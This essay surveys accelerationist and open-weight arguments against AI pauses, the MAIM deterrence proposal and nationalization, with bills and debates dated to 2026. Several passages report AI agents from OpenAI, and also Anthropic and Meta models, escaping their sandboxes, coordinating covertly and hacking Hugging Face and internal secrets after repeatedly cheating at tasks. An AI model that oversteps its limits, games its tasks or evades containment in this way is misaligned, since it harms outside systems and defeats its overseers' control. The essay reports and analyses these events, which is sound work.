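# Accelerationist and open-source arguments against AI pauses, nonproliferation and nationalization

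## What are the pause, MAIM and nationalized-AI proposals, and who opposes them?

Accelerationists and open-source advocates, mostly technologists, investors and researchers, argue that many developers should compete to build advanced AI quickly and that anyone should be able to download the results. They are responding to proposals to slow, restrict or take over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

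A pause, or moratorium, would halt the development of more capable AI, voluntarily or by enforcement, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Under nationalization, a government would run or control advanced AI development, for example in a single "Manhattan Project" like the one that built the atomic bomb. A newer proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed it alongside nonproliferation, which means keeping AI chips, model weights and weapon-relevant capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published and moved to Meta later that year.

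### Open and closed weights

Much of the dispute is about who holds a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights more or less has the model, and needs only hardware powerful enough to run it.

A company with a closed model keeps the model's trained parameters on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. It can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models "open source", even though the training data and code may stay private.

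Nobody can recall an open-weight release, because the copies sit on other people's machines. They keep working even if the developer deletes the original, and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. Hendrycks and colleagues write that users can train the model further on dangerous material, such as virology papers, or strip out its safeguards, and that the developer cannot monitor what anyone does with it. Later improvements can also bring out abilities that the original safety tests missed. They grant that releasing weights has clear benefits and can even help safety research, but they object to a commitment to release every model, whatever it can do.

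### From a six-month pause to a proposed ban

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

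The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause has 31,810 signatures. Signatories include Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that neither AI research in general nor products already on the market would have to stop, which was a smaller request than many people assumed. The leading labs kept training despite the letter.

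In 2025 the institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, cited two lab leaders in support of slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored trying to slow down if other countries did the same.

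Sanders went further on September 23, 2026, when he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites recent accidents in which, as the companies acknowledged, AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also cites the companies' past promises to halt development if their safeguards fell behind.

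The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That threshold is lower than "vastly better than humans", since a model slightly better than people at most tasks would be illegal. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), set it lower still, at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

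The ban also covers systems that are not superintelligent but have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Of the six characteristics, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions systems' capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first on the list, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw AI now in use. The ban on possession would seem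 to cover a person who had merely downloaded an open-weight model with one of these characteristics.

The pause applies to systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. Stan reported that it would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and, according to Roll Call, get final approval before any public release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and in their first summary the sponsors threatened companies with "the corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. In November, Casar floated a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI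 repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Its critics include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed the bill as going too far when the sponsors announced it, but he wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

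### *Superintelligence Strategy* and MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers will stop if asked. Their strategy combines deterrence between powerful states, nonproliferation toward more dangerous or less predictable actors, and competitiveness, by which they mean national strength.

The deterrence part starts from the position of a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what the authors call a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over other states. The watching state loses either way and so has a reason to stop the project before it finishes. The authors think it also has the means, and they arrange these as a ladder:

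1. Spies learn what the rival is building, by reading developers' workplace messages or hacking their phones.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the work. They tamper with data, weights or chips so that the finished model disappoints, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear program.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or the power plants that feed it.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data center, a step the authors consider probably unnecessary.
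5. The conflict widens to threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Protecting an AI project from all these attacks is difficult. No state can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that seeks dominance must therefore expect a rival to disable its project, and the authors hope this will deter it from trying. They compare the result to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared strike first. They think MAIM is already the default condition and states need only recognize it.

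They do think the standoff needs upkeep. States should make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war, and should build large data centers far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that can check a site without revealing its secrets, would help to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. The standoff is meant to end in calmer times, when states could jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, and share the benefits. They deny advocating attacks and say they are analyzing a dynamic, as Cold War strategists did. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an ally, called the paper "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

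Threats of sabotage do little to deter terrorists, so nonproliferation aims to limit what rogue actors can do. The first of its three parts, compute security, treats advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses naming each chip's recipient, inspectors would check that chips were at their recorded locations, and firmware could estimate a chip's location and shut it down if it was in the wrong country.

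Information security, the second lever, protects weights and research ideas from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who might leak them on principle. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not propose keeping out the best foreign intelligence services, because that could take years and drive away foreign researchers. It does propose that states agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. AI security, the last lever, applies to models that the public can use. It includes training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, verifying the identity of customers who want sensitive capabilities, and mandatory government tests. Unlike the Sanders-Casar approach, the paper argues that licensing may not keep up with AI and favors making developers partly liable when someone uses their systems to do great harm.

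Competitiveness includes drones, visas for AI scientists and legal duties for AI agents, but the top priority is domestic chip factories. Taiwan makes nearly all high-end AI chips, and a Chinese invasion would cut off the West's supply.

### The strategies its authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss three alternatives in the same paper. The first, which they call the hands-off or "YOLO" strategy, would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, and they call it neither credible nor coherent. By their account, its supporters oppose mandatory tests for weapons capabilities, would sell chips to adversaries, and want American companies to keep releasing advanced model weights. They write that these supporters see no real threat in that because they believe AI is defense-dominant, meaning that it helps defenders more than attackers when both have it. Hendrycks and colleagues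 believe attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, because cures take far longer to develop than pathogens take to spread, and the software that runs power grids and water plants can go unpatched for years.

Both the name "hands-off" and the summary of that position come from its critics. It corresponds to "Accelerate" in the same critics' table of low, medium and high control, but it combines positions on testing, chip exports and open weights that people may hold separately.

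They also reject a moratorium, at least a voluntary one. They argue that militaries want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

The third rejected strategy is monopoly, in which one project tries to take sole control of advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, oppose the idea. They picture the project as a desert compound that satellites can easily see, and they expect China to attack or sabotage it rather than accept American dominance. They also put nationalization at the high-control end of their table and favor light legislation instead, so they are closer to the accelerationists on state ownership than on any other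 issue.

### The opponents and their interests

Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is the best-known statement of the accelerationist case. The firm invests in AI companies including OpenAI and the open-weight developer Mistral, so rules that slow such companies or raise their costs would reduce its returns. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Andreessen calling AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable", but identify him only as "an AI venture capitalist".

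Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want faster technological progress, above all in AI, with little regulation. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first posted as Beff Jezos, runs Extropic, a start-up that designs AI computing hardware and stands to gain if demand for computing grows.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, and led AI research at Meta for years. He doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to them, so he has a professional and financial stake in being right.

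Companies that publish open-weight models have included Meta, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Giving a model away can draw developers to a company's other products and weaken rivals who charge for access. Many academic researchers favor open weights because they cannot afford to train large models and need the weights to study how such models work. Advocates of release usually want regulators to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools and information.

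People can favor open weights without being accelerationists. For example, a researcher may want today's models published and still support mandatory testing, or even a halt before superintelligence. Accelerationists may also be willing to invest in a closed lab, as a16z has done.

Closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money from access to their best models, and free models of similar quality reduce that income. Limits on open weights would protect them from this competition, and large firms can afford licenses and tests more easily than start-ups can. But a real pause would hurt these labs, because each depends on selling newer and better models. That may be one reason Hassabis and Amodei attached the condition that others slow down too.

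## Why do Andreessen and effective accelerationists say slowing AI does harm?

Andreessen made his case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published in June 2023, three months after the open letter calling for a pause, and again in his manifesto of October 16, 2023. He thinks people have a "moral obligation" to develop AI and spread it widely, so he believes that anyone who slows it down does harm, even if they mean to be careful.

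### From economic growth to "a form of murder"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so growth has to come from technology. He thinks that when a society stops growing, people fight over a fixed amount of wealth and the society eventually collapses.

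He then argues that markets direct technology better than planners do. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that the people closest to the buyer have useful knowledge that a central office never gets. A seller who guesses wrong loses customers and has to change or close. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society. If that holds for AI, slowing an AI company hurts the public far more than it hurts the shareholders.

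Andreessen treats AI as special because he sees it as a "universal problem solver". He expects it to prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If someone stops such an AI from existing, he considers the deaths it would have prevented "a form of murder".

Calling delay "murder" is too strong, because most people distinguish killing from failing to save, and they accept that drug trials take years even though some patients die waiting. But delay does have victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. President Nixon called for 1,000 American plants by 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold a technology back until someone shows it is safe. He thinks this may be the West's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime.

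The step about markets is weaker. Sellers learn from their mistakes after the damage is done, which is fine when the damage is small and repairable. But this does little for victims who were never customers, and nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Nordhaus estimated who gets the benefits of a technology, not who suffers the harms. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) objected that Andreessen had listed "risk management" and "tech ethics" as enemy ideas. At the time, witnesses in the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were describing the consequences of ignoring both at a company.

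In the a16z essay, Andreessen discusses five risks of AI and dismisses four of them: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. On jobs, he argues that automation lowers prices and that people spend what they save on other things, which creates new work. On inequality, he argues that owners of a technology earn the most by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from sports cars to cheaper models.

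Andreessen agrees that the fifth risk is real, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He also fears that China will dominate AI. But he thinks AI is too easy to copy for a ban to work without a world government watching every computer. He would instead enforce existing laws against the crimes themselves and use AI for defense, for example in cybersecurity and biology.

### Does AI have aims of its own?

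The lives argument depends heavily on Andreessen's dismissal of the first risk, that AI will decide to kill humanity. He calls this idea a "category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to compete for survival, whereas AI is math and code that people own and control. He writes that AI "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

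Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, replied to the June essay the same year in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He agreed that regulation often backfires and that people exaggerate the dangers of misinformation and inequality. But he objected that people do not automatically control what they build, and that Andreessen had not engaged with the worry that people may fail to control advanced AI.

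Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also rejects the view that AI is just a machine. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) called today's systems "a real and mysterious creature" and complained that some people spend huge sums to persuade the public otherwise. But "creature" is only a metaphor, like Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, and is no better as evidence.

The actual behavior of AI systems is more informative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, an AI software company. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), independent testers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly cheated to accomplish tasks, and that this led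 to the breakout.

This doesn't show that the agents were alive or wanted anything in the human sense, but the danger doesn't depend on that. If training pushes a system to finish its tasks, it may use means its owners have forbidden. Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis from people who warn about AI. His own claim that people control AI is testable, and it was false for those agents that week. He could fairly answer that cheating at a task is far from exterminating humanity.

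Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster also fits badly with his own manifesto, where he says that engineers are "literally making sand think" and that he expects an "intelligence takeoff". Someone who expects that much of AI can't easily rule out danger on the grounds that AI is a program like any other.

### How much safety would justify a year's delay?

Andreessen doesn't estimate how many lives AI would save, so the following numbers are only an illustration. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent 5% of those deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 3 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, all of whom would die in an extinction, so the delay would break even if it cut the probability of extinction by

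3 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00037, or about 0.037 percentage points.

That is about one chance in 2,700.

The 5% should stand for what AI will eventually achieve, since a year's delay also pushes back every later improvement by a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, the delay would lead to 30 million deaths, and the break-even cut in risk would be about 0.37 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the break-even cut would be only 0.73 points. It would be lower for a pause like the one proposed in 2023, which would leave existing AI in use, so patients would lose only what better models could have added. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept delay for a much smaller cut in risk.

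These thresholds are far below some estimates of the danger. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as seeing a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers go as fast as they can. "Disastrously" may include outcomes short of extinction. But even if the risk of extinction were only 1%, a one-year pause could save more lives than it lost by removing less than 4% of that risk, under the original assumption.

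Counting lives therefore favors faster AI development only if the risk of extinction is close to zero, as Andreessen believes, or if a pause would not reduce that risk.

### Could a pause raise the risk?

Accelerationists often argue that pausing AI would make the world more dangerous. Andreessen argues that a pause would hold back defensive tools that could stop criminals and terrorists, and that a government strong enough to enforce it everywhere would itself be a threat. Verdon adds that top-down control fails when leaders are corrupt or misinformed. Another worry is that rival countries would keep developing AI anyway. These harms are all possible, but neither man tries to weigh them against the danger of going ahead.

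Another fear is that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", in which only gradual improvements in chips would drive progress. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

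KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. That seems right over the very long run, but Andreessen's example of nuclear power suggests a slowdown can last for decades.

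Patel, who isn't part of the accelerationist movement, has raised a different objection. He takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he said he expects superintelligence by 2030. In September 2026, Sanders quoted Patel's description of the OpenAI agents in a call for an immediate pause. Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" and replied that pausing now would make a takeover more likely.

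Tech Times UK reported that he would support a pause shortly before an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Its purpose would be to ensure that the AIs involved were well monitored, reliably did what people intended and could make their successors do so too. He warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing capacity would keep growing in the meantime. The usual concern about this growth is that developers would make a sudden leap when the pause ended, with less time to notice problems. That conflicts with wolajacy's concern, since investors can't both abandon AI during a pause and keep paying for more chips.

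Some supporters of a pause have an answer to Patel's question, including Christiano, who gave his on Patel's podcast. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, on this view, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

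In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. When this pause ended would therefore depend on another government. Christiano's pause would end when the labs were secure, which outsiders could at least try to check.

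### The physics behind effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists add an argument that would hold even if AI saved no lives. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement to a May 2022 tweet by Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon said in an online discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that the founders chose the name partly to "troll" effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn attention to AI risk. Andreessen put Verdon's account first on the manifesto's list of "patron saints", which also includes Adam Smith.

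Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea associated with the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and release it as heat. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. He explains life as matter that does this by copying itself, evolution as a special case of the same process, and intelligence as a faster version that finds patterns useful for getting resources.

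The Crooks theorem, one of the results behind England's work, doesn't show that the future with the most energy use is the most probable one. It compares the probability that a process runs forward with the probability that it runs in reverse. The more entropy the process produces, the less likely it is to reverse. For example, a burned forest will not unburn, but that doesn't mean every forest is likely to burn.

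Verdon next extends the idea to society. He calls companies and states "meta-organisms" because they consist of many agents acting together. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilization as a whole. He concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence that keeps rearranging society to capture more energy and value.

Verdon uses this to argue against regulation. He says officials work with crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe. To make it easier to control, they reduce its variance, meaning the range of things people and firms try. In his view, a society that does this adapts more slowly and eventually falls behind one that lets people experiment. He supports the claim with Fisher's theorem, which the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

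The theorem is easiest to see with organisms that copy themselves exactly. Suppose that type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population and grows at a rate *mᵢ*, its fitness, and that the average rate is *m̄*. Types that grow faster than average gain share:

d*pᵢ*/d*t* = *pᵢ*(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)

If each type's own growth rate stays the same, the average changes only because the shares change:

d*m̄*/d*t* = Σ *pᵢ*(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)² = the variance in fitness

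If half the population grows at 1% a year and half at 3%, the average growth rate is 2% and the variance is 0.0001, so the average starts to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year.

In sexually reproducing species, only the additive genetic variance in fitness counts, which is the part that comes from adding together the separate effects of genes. Differences due to luck do not count. Average fitness rises at exactly this rate only under restrictive conditions, such as a constant environment, no new mutations, and fitness that does not depend on which other types are common. More generally, the theorem describes only the part of the change that natural selection causes directly, and a worsening environment can cancel that part out.

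These conditions don't carry over easily to markets. Firms imitate, merge and lobby, and they have nothing that works quite like genes. A successful AI company also changes the environment for everyone else. Selection also uses up variance. In the example, improvement stops once the faster type takes over. Markets can lose variance in the same way when one firm drives out the others, so someone who values variance might want antitrust enforcement as well as less regulation.

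Fisher's theorem also has nothing to do with human welfare. Fitness means leaving more copies, and a deadly virus can be very fit. Verdon may still be right that regulators know too little to steer AI well, but that is an argument about the limits of knowledge, like Hayek's, and Fisher's theorem adds little support.

### "The will of the universe"

Verdon says that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations. A reader's comment on Beff's post objects by describing a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but it doesn't follow that your mother should die. Similarly, the fact that physics pushes matter in some direction doesn't mean that people should help it along.

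Accelerationists could reply that they value intelligence and growth for their own sake and use physics only to work out how to get more of them. That avoids the mistake, but then physics doesn't support the values themselves, and people who value human survival more have no reason to adopt them. It's also hard to see why people would need to promote intelligence and growth if the universe already favors them.

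Verdon says effective accelerationism has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. He calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He argues that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent new branches of evolution out of fear.

However, AI successors might not care about humans. Verdon replies that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but he offers no evidence. A conscious successor could still take resources that people need. Verdon himself says that selection favors whatever captures energy best, which seems as good a reason for alarm as for confidence.

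In November 2026, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them. A key disagreement was how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). This is some evidence that future AIs will treat people well, but the July agents showed that a model can be pleasant to its users and still break out of its restrictions.

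Andreessen and Verdon want different things for humanity. Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets "pro-human" and says that machines work for us. He counts human deaths when he argues against slowing AI, so by his measure a future in which AI replaced humanity would be the worst possible result, though a post-humanist could consider it a success.

### What Andreessen and Verdon say now

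Andreessen does not seem to have changed his mind. On January 1, 2026, his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), an episode in which he and his co-founder discuss the manifesto. That June, the author and podcaster Michael Malice interviewed him in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026). According to the firm's summary, Andreessen argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity, and that AI will expand what people can do rather than replace them. He said much the same in 2023. The interview came out shortly before the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the attack.

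It is harder to tell whether Verdon's views have changed. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Hsu's undated interview with him for the documentary *Machine God*, covers his physics framework and the debate over a pause. Two of its chapters are titled "Accelerate or Die" and "Doomers Power Centralization". These themes are familiar from 2022, and nothing in them suggests that he has softened his views.

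## Why do LeCun and open-weight advocates reject pauses and restricted models?

Yann LeCun opposes a pause because he thinks nobody is close to building the AI that a pause would stop. In a keynote at the United Nations on June 23, 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that language models mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment. He said they are smart only at coding and mathematics, where reasoning happens in symbols and a computer can check the answer. In his view, AI can barely improve itself in any other field, and human-level intelligence will take much longer than two or three years.

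LeCun's technical argument is that language models can predict text because the list of words is finite. A model gives every possible next word a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a discussion after the keynote, according to a United Nations transcript, LeCun described a video camera panning slowly across the room. He said no system could predict the faces about to appear, but one could predict that people would be sitting in the seats. His company, AMI Labs, is building systems that predict abstract descriptions of this kind and use them to plan actions in the physical world.

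In Seoul on October 12, Yann LeCun rejected calls to slow AI development. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him calling an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that AI can't suddenly become superhuman because it advances gradually in many fields, and that developing it with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026).

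LeCun told the UN audience that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because users can always find a prompt that gets around their training. He also said that people who expect these models to reach human level might be entitled to worry. He is reassured because he thinks the models aren't smart enough to be very dangerous, so his case against a pause depends heavily on his forecast that they won't reach human level.

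For the smarter systems he hopes to build, he proposes guardrails that no prompt can remove. In simplified form, the system would choose a plan *a* that

minimizes *C*(*ŝ*(*a*)) subject to *Gᵢ*(*ŝ*(*a*)) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i*

Here *ŝ*(*a*) is the future the system predicts if it carries out the plan, *C* measures how far that future falls short of the task, and each *Gᵢ* is positive if the future breaks a safety rule. LeCun says such a system "can do nothing but fulfill this objective". He adds that the guardrails work only if the system's predictions are accurate. They would also have to cover every serious harm, including those nobody had thought of. Strict obedience to an objective also doesn't remove the danger that worries Geoffrey Hinton, which is that an AI pursuing a goal may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity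 could end*).

### AI progress up to December 2026

LeCun's exception for coding and mathematics now includes major results. In June, he said that models can invent new things in these fields "a little bit", which greatly underestimated them. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both results still fit LeCun's explanation, because the proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

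But the fields he exempts matter a lot for the danger, because coding is central to AI research and to hacking. An AI that can't fold laundry might still help build a better AI or break into a power company's network.

Progress hasn't been steady either. METR, which tests AI systems, analyzed OpenAI's figures on how badly OpenAI's base models predict unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it calculated that this error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A smaller error doesn't translate directly into greater ability, but the figures are evidence against LeCun's view that change is gradual.

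LeCun's claims about the physical world are better supported. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is probably too unreliable for home use, but it is a surprisingly good score for a type of AI that LeCun considers unsuited to the real world. His forecast about human-level intelligence can't be checked until 2028 or 2029.

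### Was the attack on Hugging Face preventable?

LeCun told Forlini that the July attack by OpenAI's agents was "totally preventable" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them.

The agents were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation, according to the METR review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But in six days they went far beyond the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took complete control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read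 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped these agents. But OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier and didn't stop the agents, and models from Anthropic and Meta got out too. If three leading labs make the same preventable mistake, it is reasonable to expect more such mistakes. Sandboxes also have to improve as fast as the agents get better at hacking. On July 19, the agents identified a recently disclosed flaw in a machine their test environment ran on.

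The claim that AI's risks are preventable is therefore as much a reason for safety rules as a reason not to panic. LeCun's own comparison with jets also supports such rules, since regulators must certify a new jet before it can carry passengers.

A lab's sandbox can't contain a model that people can download, because each user decides how to run it. The programmer antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but he considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab that is testing a new model. That is plausible for accidents, since the labs have the strongest models first, but the argument applies less to deliberate misuse.

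### The printing press and Project Tapestry

In his positive case for open weights, LeCun predicts that AI assistants will supply most of the information people see. Every assistant has biases, and he thinks culture and democracy will suffer if a few companies in the United States and China control them all. In his view, people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. He calls limits on access "medieval obscurantism" and compares them to a ban on the printing press in the 15th century.

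The analogy works well for a chatbot that explains textbook chemistry but less well for an agent that can carry out a cyberattack, since a printed book can't do anything on its own. Wide access also doesn't require downloadable weights, since anyone with an internet connection can use a closed chatbot, but its owner can change the answers or cut people off. In June, LeCun criticized the US government for blocking foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). A country that had downloaded a model's weights could have kept using it.

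Few countries can afford to train a leading model alone. LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, launched in 2026 with him as chief science advisor. Participants would train one model together without handing over their data. In the standard version of this technique, federated averaging, each site receives a copy of the model, trains it on local data and returns only the adjusted weights. A coordinator then averages them:

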